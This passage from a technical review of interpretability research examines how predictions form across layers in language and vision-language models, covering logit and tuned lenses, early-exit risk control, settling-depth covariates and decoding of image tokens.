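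Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens works poorly. On SICK, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with wrong demonstrations peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. SICK has three possible labels, so the peak is only about 7 to 12 points above chance. An early reading from a tuned lens may also be only a forecast. The replication extends the pattern to more models, but the logit-lens results, and especially the removal of heads, are stronger evidence that late layers cause the drop in accuracy.

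### Stopping early to limit the harm from bad context

If late layers pick up errors from the prompt, stopping early might limit the harm. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) presents a stopping rule based on this idea, with a statistical guarantee. The model stops at the first permitted layer whose top answer has a probability of at least $\lambda$. If no layer reaches this threshold, the system uses the full model's zero-shot answer, which is its answer to the question without the supplied demonstrations or documents.

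The threshold $\lambda$ comes from a set of calibration questions. For each question, Wynn and colleagues compare the error of the new rule with the error of the zero-shot answer:

$$\ell_c = \text{error with context and early exit} - \text{error of the zero-shot answer}$$

For a single right-or-wrong question, this is 1 if the context spoils the answer, −1 if it corrects it, and 0 otherwise. The average of $\ell_c$ is the risk $R$. A procedure called Learn then Test checks candidate thresholds and keeps those for which the calibration data give strong enough evidence that the risk is below a limit $\varepsilon$. The chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$ satisfies

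$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the calibration sample misleads.

The procedure requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work set negative losses to zero, which ignores the benefit of good context. Suppose the context corrects 20 answers out of 100 and spoils 10. The true average loss is −0.10, but setting negative losses to zero raises it to +0.10, so the rule would fail a limit of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both the loss and the limit, replacing $\ell_c$ with $(\ell_c+1)/2$ and $\varepsilon$ with $(\varepsilon+1)/2$. This keeps the guarantee and permits earlier exits.

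They tested the method on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, with T5-Large. The risk stayed below the chosen limit throughout. Compared with the more cautious earlier method, which clips losses, the model ran 53% fewer layers on average on the classification tasks at a limit of 0.05, and up to 81.8% fewer on SQuAD. These savings are not relative to the full model. On SQuAD, the system fell back on the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. Among the questions with misleading passages where it fell back, the zero-shot answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

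The classification prompts also avoid most of the ambiguity about which answer is correct. They use arbitrary words in place of the real labels and define them in the instructions, for instance "river" for world news and "stone" for sport. A demonstration that labels a sports story "river" therefore contradicts the instructions.

The guarantee covers only the average over a mixture of good and bad context like the one in the calibration data. In the example above, the 20 corrections offset the 10 spoiled answers. Wynn and colleagues found that the risk on wrong demonstrations alone can exceed the limit, even with clipped losses. They also had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, because the models often gave wrong answers there with high confidence.

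### Late suppression in letter counting

In these experiments the misleading information comes from the prompt, but *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues that late layers can also override a correct answer without any misleading context. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models had to count how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1".

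Trained probes still recovered the correct count from the state at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Accuracy was lower at the answer position, so some of the information seems to be lost between the two positions. The study then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention in the last layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and the last MLP by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points and the last attention almost nothing.

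These figures are weaker evidence of suppression than they look. They come from about 100 questions that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer must be ahead at the end, and if the two answers start level, the gap must widen somewhere along the way. The gap can also widen because "1" gains probability from unrelated words while the correct "2" loses nothing. The study has some causal evidence of suppression. For one attention head in Qwen's last layer, patching in its output from a run where the target answer was the correct count made that answer less likely.

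A probe accuracy of 80% also doesn't mean that the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped earlier. As Halawi and colleagues point out, high accuracy under the logit lens would be stronger evidence, because the logit lens reads the direction that the model itself decodes from. Plotting accuracy by layer at the answer position, over all questions, would test this directly. If accuracy rises well above 33% and then falls, the late layers are turning correct answers into wrong ones. If it stays near 33%, the model encoded the correct count but never ranked it first.

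### Accuracy curves in vision-language models

*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) decoded Qwen2.5-VL's answers to visual questions at intermediate layers. Accuracy was nearly zero before layer 18 and rose from there. The paper concludes that the model has not yet fused the image with the text before that layer. But guessing from the question alone would get a fair number of such questions right, so the early layers were probably not producing readable answers at all. The curve shows the depth at which answers become decodable, and the image may have reached the answer position earlier.

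Accuracy can also dip in the middle layers. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *FREE*, trained separate output classifiers for various layers of BLIP-2, an older model that connects an image encoder to a ready-made language model. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose with depth, dropped in the middle layers, then recovered. They call this a "mid-crisis" and suggest that the middle layers lose information that the deeper layers have to regain.

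Their own remedy suggests a different explanation. When they put a trained transformer layer in front of each exit, the dip shrank. That layer receives only what the model has computed by that depth, so much of the information must still have been there, either in a form that a simple classifier could not read or at other positions. They trained the added layer against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the layer's output from the model's real final state, so each exit learns to imitate the rest of the model.

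With labelled training data, the resulting system scored 79.1% on VQAv2, against 78.7% for ordinary BLIP-2, and used 1.71 times fewer parameters per prediction on average. Bajpai and Hanawal attribute the gain to less overthinking, but they had also fine-tuned the language model and trained the exits on correct answers. Without labels, the exits scored 62.1% and the full model 62.5%. The method saves computation in both cases, but the results do not show that the original BLIP-2 had better answers in its middle layers.

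The term "early exit" has another meaning in work on images. In *Skip-It?*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) use it for removing the image tokens after some layer while the text tokens continue to the end. They also study late entry, where the image tokens skip the first layers. Removing image tokens should be safe once the text positions hardly attend to them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on general visual questions was 58% whether the image tokens were removed after layer 20, 24 or 28. In Qwen2.5-VL, it was 85% with removal after layer 20 and 87% after layer 28, but on harder reasoning questions accuracy was 53% with removal after layer 20 and 59% after layer 28. So by layer 20 the text positions hold most of the image information these models use. The answer may still change after that, since later layers can continue to process this information.

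For late entry, the image tokens should also change very little in the skipped layers. Hartman and colleagues measure the change by the cosine distance between a token's states in neighbouring layers, which is 0 if they point in the same direction. They prove that if the average distance is below $\varepsilon/2$, the best possible predictions of a target from the two states differ by an average squared error of less than

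$$2(\alpha^2+\beta^2)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how fast the best prediction can change when either state changes. For a distance of 0.025 the bound is 0.2 if both constants are 1, but 20 if both are 10, which says nothing about a target between 0 and 1. A small distance is reassuring only if the prediction is not very sensitive to it. The results for image tokens that enter at layer 4 suggest that this matters:

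| Model and questions | Average distance at layer 4 | Tokens with distance below 0.05 | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with late entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, general | 0.025 | 97% | 56% | 55% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, text and documents | 0.007 | 97% | 70% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, general | 0.032 | 92% | 82% | 59% |

LLaVA-NeXT has by far the smallest distance in the table but loses 16 points. Hartman and colleagues conclude that their conditions predict when skipping is safe, and they offer an algorithm that chooses which layers to skip without labelled data. These rows are a good reason to check the result on labelled questions anyway.

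### Judging a late change of answer

If a model's prediction switches from "yellow" to "blue" near the last layer, the trajectory alone doesn't show whether the switch is a correction or a corruption, because that depends on the question. Experimenters therefore need to set the answer key before they look at the layers, and then count both corrections and corruptions.

Researchers who want to claim that a middle layer beats the final one should choose that layer on one set of questions and score it on another. Accuracy fluctuates from layer to layer, so the best of thirty layers will often beat the last one by luck.

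An exit that answers only when it is confident tends to answer the easier questions, so its accuracy should be compared with the full model's on the same questions, as Vankadaru and DuTell do. On the 90% of items in the visual benchmark NaturalBench with the clearest margins, an exit at layer index 18 matched the full model's accuracy in every model they compared, while an exit at index 16 did not. Images that contradict the language prior should be scored separately, because the final layers shifted the answers for those images towards the prior.

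## What makes an answer settle early in a language model

Suppose a vision-language model's answers to "Is there a dog in the picture?" settle ten layers earlier than its answers to "What breed is the dog?". Word frequency and the number of sensible answers could explain the gap, since "yes" is a much more common word than "spaniel" and is one of only two sensible answers. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model uses the image only when it has to name the breed. Text-only models show differences of this kind too, so anyone who wants to connect settling depth with grounding has to rule out these causes first.

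### Common words have a head start

Gupta and colleagues applied tuned lenses to four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) as the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text and about a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions, but more than 75% of its top predictions right after the first layer. Tokens outside the thousand most common are the top prediction at only about 10% of positions in the early layers, a share that roughly quadruples by the last layer.

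Most of these early predictions change in later layers. In Pythia-6.9B, almost 80% of the common tokens that rank first after layer 1 no longer do at the final layer, and the same is true of nearly all the rare ones. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". The early layers have gathered little context, so they promote generally frequent words, which later layers replace with words that fit the text.

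Early guesses that match the final prediction complicate the measurement of settling depth. At about 15% of all positions (0.75 × 0.20), a common token leads after layer 1 and is also the final prediction. Common tokens make up about 33% of final predictions, so nearly half of them (15 out of 33) already lead after the first of 32 layers. Some will lose the lead and later regain it. The rest will appear to have settled at layer 1, although the default guess may simply have been right.

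A rare word can also settle early if the word before it practically determines it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied a tuned lens to a 12-layer model and found that "Lincoln" leads from the first layer after "Abraham". As with "banana" and "yellow", the association alone is enough to produce the word. In a prompt about the speed of light, however, "second" reaches the top only at the last layer. Across 204,800 tokens, the lens ranked the true next token first at some layer in 47% of cases but at the last layer in only 39%, so a token that takes the lead can lose it at a later layer.

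### Does the lens create the frequency pattern?

The pattern disappears with the logit lens, and rare tokens dominate the early top predictions instead. This is probably because the logit lens can't decode these layers. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare tokens, so a nearly random prediction will usually be one of them. But the tuned lens was trained on outputs in which common tokens dominate, so it might create the pattern itself. Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for this.

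They first compared the average probability that the tuned lens gives each token with the final layer's average. The two matched well, so the lens does not give common tokens too much probability overall. But they would also match if the early states contained no information. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a model's output and every other token makes up less. The best a lens could do with an uninformative state is to give each token its average probability. "The" would then get the correct 5% at every position and would always be the top prediction.

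The other check is more convincing. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after reducing the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. If the lens had merely learned how often each token occurs, it should now have ranked "the" far lower, but "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. However, they reduced the weight of only one token. If other common words have rows in the unembedding similar to the row for "the", training the lens to promote them may have promoted "the" as well. Reducing the weight of all ten tokens at once would be a stronger test.

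A bias from training need not appear at every layer, although Gupta and colleagues also argue that it would because all the translators have the same training objective. A lens falls back on average frequencies only where the state contains little information about the next word, which is mainly in the early layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the tuned lens's early improvement came from a constant vector, which is consistent with this.

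It remains unclear whether the early layers actively promote common words or just contain too little information for the lens to predict anything more specific. Either way, common-word answers will tend to settle earlier than rare-word answers in tuned-lens readings.

### Function words and content words

Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast between parts of speech. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that was a function word or punctuation mark.

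Frequency explains some of this, but function words may also need less context. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that an earlier type of neural language model used only the last ten tokens to predict a determiner, while more distant text affected its predictions of nouns and verbs. In its early layers, a model has had few opportunities to bring in distant text, so predictions from those layers should be relatively good for words that don't depend on it.

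However, Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024) report the opposite order in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*. They decoded the intermediate layers of Llama 2 chat models with the models' own output matrix and recorded the first layer at which the top token matched the final layer's. In translations from German to English, adjectives matched at layer 19.4 on average and nouns at 19.8, but determiners at 25.7 and punctuation at 26.8.

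The choice of lens may explain the reversal, because the logit lens doesn't bias early predictions toward common words. The task may also explain it. In a translation, the German noun largely determines the English noun, whereas the choice between "the" and "a", or between a comma and another clause, depends on how the English sentence is structured. The two studies used different lenses, tasks and models, so comparing their results can't separate these explanations.

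An example from Chen and colleagues suggests that the choice of lens does not fully explain the disagreement about word class. They also used an untrained readout, and in GPT-OSS-120B's answer to a science question, words like "and" and "is" often converged early. Tokens that followed a plus or equals sign converged late, as did the answer itself. However, this is only one text, and their criterion for settling is looser. The example also shows an effect of repetition, as the answer "13" gradually surfaced in earlier layers after the model had written it once. Applying both lenses to the same translations would be an easy way to resolve the disagreement.

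### Later parts of an answer come more easily

A token's position in the answer has a more consistent effect. For facts with three-token answers, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Shan and colleagues found the same pattern within words in several languages, where the first fragment tended to need more layers than the rest. They used an untrained readout, so this effect, unlike that of word class, does not seem to depend on the lens.

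Longer answers also settle later. Single-token answers became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, but the first token of a longer answer did so only at about layer 25 in both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to predict the rest of a longer answer before it can produce the first token. But tokenizers tend to keep common names whole and split rare ones, so the difference may be another effect of frequency.

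These figures include only correct answers. Gupta and colleagues also examined wrong answers, using Gemini 2.5 to identify where each one ended. In these, the first token of a multi-token answer no longer needed more layers than a single-token answer, which is hard to explain if longer names always require more planning. Later tokens still generally needed fewer layers. Studies of settling depth should therefore report correct and incorrect answers separately.

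### Options, labels and languages

On multiple-choice questions, the model ranks the valid options at the top in earlier layers and selects among them in later ones. Gupta and colleagues found this on MMLU exam questions and three classification tasks, using four solved examples in each prompt, and confirmed it by patching between film-review and MMLU prompts.

In three of the four models, the switch from letters to "positive" or "negative" in the patching experiment happened near the layer where the lens's top predictions first included only valid options. In Llama3-8B, the transition appeared too late in the lens. For film reviews, "neutral" stayed near the top although it was not an option, and for MMLU a lowercase letter sometimes replaced a capital. The model had apparently narrowed down the kind of answer well before the lens's top predictions matched the exact list of options.

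The patching experiment shows that the late state already determines which set of labels the answer comes from. It doesn't show when the model evaluates the options, so it doesn't confirm Gupta and colleagues' description of the later phase as reasoning between the options. Wong and colleagues found signs of evaluation at earlier positions. They trained a probe on school science questions to predict, from the state at the line break after each option, whether that option was correct. From the middle layers onwards, the probe also ranked the options perfectly on simple colour questions. Late settling at the answer position may therefore mostly reflect looking up the label, so settling depths from multiple-choice and open questions are not directly comparable.

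A steady preference for one option makes that option seem to settle early. Models show such preferences outside film reviews too. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B favoured "A" in the middle layers, and GPT2-XL had extreme preferences.

The style of the labels makes a difference even when the model does equally well with each. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 100 science questions with three kinds of label. The largest jump came at layer 18 each time, but how much accuracy remained to be gained after it varied:

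| Labels | Accuracy just after the jump | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 68% | 71% |
| A, B, C, D | 59% | 74% |
| i, ii, iii, iv | 56% | 73% |

With 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between ordinary numerals and the other labels after the jump is larger than that. Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that models have seen letters and ordinary numerals more often than Roman ones in multiple-choice questions. This fits their results for Qwen, but not the results here, where letters and Roman numerals behave similarly.

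The language of the answer also has an effect. When Shan and colleagues used the 32-layer Llama-2-7B chat model for translation, tokens first matched the final output at average layers of 22.4 to 22.8 when the target language was English and 23.1 to 24.7 when it was another language. A difference of one or two layers between English and German versions of a visual benchmark would therefore not be surprising, even if the model used the images in the same way.

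### Do harder questions settle later?

It seems natural that a harder question should need more layers, but two studies found no sign of this. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the computation at later positions. From these effects $e_\ell$ they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

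$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

The score did not rise with the difficulty level of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. With 20 examples per level, the experiments could have missed a small effect. The score also measures which layers influence later tokens, not when a prediction settles.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) used a measure closer to settling depth, the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final output falls below half its maximum. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this was layer 25 for everyday sentence completion, grade-school arithmetic and competition mathematics. In other models, the layer varied a little between tasks, without a consistent trend. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can be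 unstable. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it gave layer 20 for sentence completion, layer 1 for arithmetic and layer 24 for competition problems.

Both studies averaged over many tokens, which could hide a real effect. Suppose a worked solution has 200 tokens and difficulty delays only ten of them, by five layers each. The average depth then rises by 10 × 5 / 200 = 0.25 layers, which would be easy to miss.

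Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this problem by studying a single token. Their prompts are short family stories. In one, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the correct continuation is "daughter". The model has to combine between 2 and 10 relations, called hops, and there are 100 stories for each number of hops. The stories contain no irrelevant facts, and every answer is one of 14 single-token words for relatives. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state is to a readable answer, not what later layers would turn it into.

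The pretrained models tested had up to 14 billion parameters and came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. In all of them, words for relatives dominated the readings from about two-thirds of the way up through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer however many hops the story had. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for the easier stories.

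The total probability of all 14 words also rose earlier for the easier stories in these larger models. So some of the delay on harder stories is in predicting what kind of word comes next, not just which relative is correct. Format also affected accuracy. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy in the middle layers but only 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened because the model's later training used a different prompt format.

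They then used patching to trace how information moves through the model. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and copied a single state from the original run into the changed one. If $d$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, the recovery is

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}}-d_{\text{changed}}}\right\}$$

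A value of 1 means the copied state fully restores the original preference. Recovery from the position of the changed word dropped at earlier layers in longer stories, which means the models began to pass the information on sooner. The information also reached the final position earlier in stories about siblings only, but not in stories with more varied relations. A model can thus use more layers on a harder question by starting earlier, without settling later.

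Fine-tuning made the differences clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. LoRA trains small additions to existing weight matrices, here only those in the attention layers, while full fine-tuning changes every weight. Patching showed that both versions used more layers to combine information when a story had more hops. After full fine-tuning, the logit lens also showed the correct answer later for these stories, especially in larger models, whereas after LoRA the answer appeared at similar depths regardless of the number of hops.

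Full fine-tuning raised the perplexity of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text from 15.6 to over 1,000, compared with 15.7 after LoRA. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories longer than those in training. The clearest effect of difficulty on settling depth therefore comes from models that can do little beyond the task they were fine-tuned on. Among ordinary pretrained models, only some of the larger ones show evidence of the effect.

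Even there, the cause may be length rather than difficulty. A story with more hops also has more sentences, so the model has to find the relevant words in a longer text. Padding the short stories with irrelevant facts until they match the long ones in length would tell the two explanations apart.

### What to record

Before attributing a difference in settling depth to grounding, a study should record at least the following for each answer:

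| Covariate | What to record | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | How common the final token is in ordinary text | Common tokens settle earlier with the tuned lens; the logit lens does not give them this head start |
| Word class | Part of speech of the final token | Function words settle earlier in ordinary text read with the tuned lens, but later in translations read with the logit lens |
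| Position in the answer | Which token of the answer, and whether it begins a word | First tokens settle later, subsequent ones earlier |
| Association and repetition | Whether the preceding words nearly determine the token, or the model has already written it | Earlier |
| Option bias | Which option leads at each layer, averaged over balanced questions | The favoured option settles earlier, the others later |
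| Answer format | Open or multiple-choice, label style, language, spelling variants | English answers settle earlier than others; split spellings delay settling; the effect of label style depends on the model |
| Difficulty | Number of reasoning steps, prompt length, whether the answer is correct | More steps mean later settling in some larger models, and no clear change in many others |

The simplest way to control for most of these is to compare runs that end in the same token and use the same format. If "yes" settles at layer 12 for one set of images and at layer 18 for another, neither word frequency nor a general preference for "yes" can explain the gap, though difficulty still might. When the answers have to differ, regressing settling depth on the covariates can estimate how much of the gap they explain. Word frequency and word class are strongly correlated, so the data should include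 some common nouns and rare function words.

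## Applying the readout to a vision-language model

Anyone who studies the blue banana also has to choose which input positions to apply the lens to, and the image alone takes up hundreds of them. A reading shows what the model has encoded about part of the picture if taken at an image token, and what the model is about to output if taken at the answer position.

### What each position can show

In most vision-language models the image comes before the question, and attention brings in information only from earlier positions. The states at the image tokens therefore can't depend on the question, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues point out in *Encoded but Unused* (2026). The blue banana produces the same image-token states whether the user asks for the colour of this banana or the usual colour of bananas. If "yellow" shows up there, it may come from the shape of the fruit but not from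 the wording of the question.

This separation disappears if the question comes before the image. It also disappears in PaliGemma, which lets image tokens attend to the whole prompt.

The reading at the answer position depends on the image, the question and the model's general biases, so it helps to compare it with the reading at the image tokens. If the object is blue, and the readout favours "blue" at the image tokens but "yellow" at the answer position, the model probably encoded the right colour but failed to use it.

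### How image tokens decode into words

Groups led by Clement Neo and Nick Jiang applied the logit lens to image tokens in 2024 and 2025. Veikherman and colleagues say this early work showed that the tokens covering an object often decode to a word for it, and that the words become clearer in the middle and late layers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) report in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that Jiang's group kept a word's highest probability across all layers for each patch. This gives a map of the image for any chosen word.

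Veikherman and colleagues show typical readings from LLaVA-1.6. Image tokens from a plate gave uninformative readings in the early layers and decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. But for two other objects, "hat" and "bowl" ranked first in the earliest layers, so the depth at which readings become informative varies even within one model.

Many words appear only in late layers partly because of how the logit lens reads them. *LatentLens* compares each image token with the states of words in about three million captions, taken from several layers of the same language model, and returns the closest matches. A GPT-5 judge checked whether any of the top five words fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all layers, 68% of image tokens passed with this method and 24% with the logit lens. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because chance matches are more likely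 with words from captions, which all describe pictures, than with the logit lens's vocabulary, which is full of word fragments. The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image, which makes chance matches easier.

Image tokens that had just entered the language model most resembled text states from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. The output matrix does not decode such states well, which helps explain why the logit lens struggles. The logit lens also tends to show what might come next, as when it gave "potato" for a patch containing the written word "couch".

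In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) made image tokens readable with the model's own weights. They asked four models to transcribe a word printed on a photograph and found the attention heads that promote the transcribed word. When they disabled the top 10% of heads, the models could no longer transcribe the word. When they redirected these heads to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced "feathers", so the heads handle more than text.

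In each head, a matrix $W_V$ extracts part of the state that the head attends to, and a matrix $W_O$ writes the result into the residual stream at the position being updated. Feucht and colleagues add up these products over the selected heads and apply the logit lens to the result:

$$M = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V, \qquad z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(M h_\ell)$$

This "verbalization lens" approximates what the heads would write if they all attended to that one image token. It produces sensible words from layer 0, before the language model has done any processing. On everyday photographs, it almost perfectly separated images that contain an object from images that don't at every layer, while the plain logit lens did so well only in late layers. So the information is present from the start, but in directions that the output matrix can't decode.

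The lens is much worse at locating objects. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average overlap between its maps and the true outlines was 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. The logit lens scored 0.16. This may be because models store information about the whole image in arbitrary tokens, so "blue" at a token on the banana might describe the sky behind it.

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the models use these directions. For a photograph of a tractor, they removed the "tractor" direction from the image tokens and added the "revolver" direction. Qwen3-VL-8B then described a revolver modified to resemble a classic car. This is good causal evidence, but they edited every layer at once, so it doesn't show at which depth the model uses the information.

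In late layers, the top word can also be misleading because a component shared by text states in general can obscure the image content. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that image tokens in layers 26 to 28 decoded to commas, "a" and "in". Removing this component made the same tokens decode to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the correction works.

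Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that the maps often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They attribute this to the mixing of image and text tokens, and propose a loss that trains image tokens inside an object's bounding box to decode to the object's name. The loss sharpens the maps but changes the model, like the trained exits discussed earlier. Their explanation is doubtful, because a later text token can copy information from an image token but can't remove any.

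Veikherman and colleagues' results suggest that the image tokens still contain the information. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they recovered an object's colour from these tokens by using the output matrix to rank the colour words. Their classifier scored a true colour above a false one 94% of the time, compared with 78% for a classifier based on the colour word's highest probability. Ranking the candidate answers is therefore better than checking whether one of them becomes the top word.

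### How many errors come from unused evidence?

*Encoded but Unused* uses this ranking to estimate how often a model answers a question wrongly even though its image tokens contain the evidence for the right answer. Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs.

For each image token on the object, they compute the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. Averaging this share over the object's region gives one score per layer, and they train a classifier on the scores from all layers. A second classifier checks whether the model has located the object. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

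They then apply the classifiers to the questions that the model answered wrongly. The share of errors with detected evidence is the estimate, but the classifiers make mistakes, so the study also derives bounds. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the evidence present, $u$ the share in which the classifiers find none, and $q$ the probability that they find none when it really is missing. Errors with missing evidence contribute $q(1-\mu)$ to $u$, so

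$$u \ge q(1-\mu) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{u}{q}$$

Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so Veikherman and colleagues substitute the rate at which the classifiers find nothing when moderate noise partly obscures the object. They assume the true $q$ is at least this high.

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with the evidence present, estimate | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Lower bound | 77.5% | 61.0% |

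For LLaVA, $u$ is 15.6%, and the published bound implies a substitute value of about 69% for $q$, since $1 - 0.156/0.69 \approx 0.775$. The assumption could fail if the classifiers often detect evidence that isn't there, for example because an object's usual colour misleads them. Unused evidence would still account for most of LLaVA's errors unless such false detections occurred in more than 69% of the cases with missing evidence. For Qwen the limit is 40%, so that result is less secure.

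Another weakness is that the answer key merges detailed labels into a few options, so an octagonal object counts as "triangular". A model that calls a stop sign "round" is marked wrong, while a classifier trained on the same labels may well find evidence for "triangular". However, this affects only some shape questions, and the results were similar for colour and material.

To test their diagnosis further, Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from text tokens to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others, but made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with detected evidence supports their diagnosis. The intervention leaves the image tokens unchanged, so the corrections among the other errors came either from evidence that the classifiers had missed or from luck. Most errors with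 detected evidence remained, so insufficient attention to the object is at most part of the problem.

The evidence became readable at different depths, depending on the attribute and the model. In Qwen, material was already easy to read in early layers, while the readability of colour and object identity rose sharply near the final layer. In LLaVA, object identity became readable more gradually.

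### When the answer forms

*How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025) divides the layers into stages at the answer position with probes rather than a lens. Yu and Lee showed models photographs of dogs and asked whether the image shows an animal. At every layer, they trained a probe to name the breed from the state at the last position of the prompt. They then changed the question and tested the same probes. If accuracy drops at some layer, the state there has changed with the question.

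In LLaVA-1.5, replacing "show" with "feature" made little difference in layers 1 to 4, but lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. Accuracy recovered in later layers, but stayed low there when the question was about a plane, which changes the correct answer to "no". Asking for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no" changes only how the model expresses its decision. With this change, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee infer that the model decides in layers 12 to 15 and prepares the specific output word afterwards.

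| Stage | LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual encoding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining the image with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Task reasoning | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer decoding | 16 onwards | 21–28 |

LLaVA-Next, which uses a Llama 3 language model, followed nearly the same pattern as LLaVA-1.5. The stage boundaries are approximate, and Yu and Lee also give layers 5 to 13 for the second stage in LLaVA-1.5.

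The evidence doesn't fully support the names of the stages. The probes identify the breed, which is not what the question is about. A drop in their accuracy shows that the new wording disturbed the breed information or moved it to other directions, but it doesn't show what the layer was computing. The format experiment is the most useful part because it suggests that a decision can exist several layers before it can be decoded as a word with the output matrix.

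Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, used the logit lens to find out when the word itself appears. They tracked the lead of the correct token $y^*$ over its strongest competitor in the whole vocabulary:

$$\Delta M_\ell = z_\ell(y^*) - \max_{y \neq y^*} z_\ell(y)$$

The results below are for POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture. The study numbers the layers from 0.

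| Model | Layers | When the correct token leads | AUROC of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Emerges around layer 21, largest lead at 31 | 0.72 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 18 | Peaks at layer 14, then partly declines | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | Rises and falls repeatedly, largest lead at 27 | 0.63 |

The AUROC here measures how well the lead separates questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Mann and colleagues call the lead strongly predictive, but computing it requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used to warn users of errors. At the last layer, the lead would separate right from wrong answers perfectly by definition, as long as the model uses the expected spelling, so values of 0.63 to 0.72 show that the lead at an intermediate depth is only loosely related to the final result.

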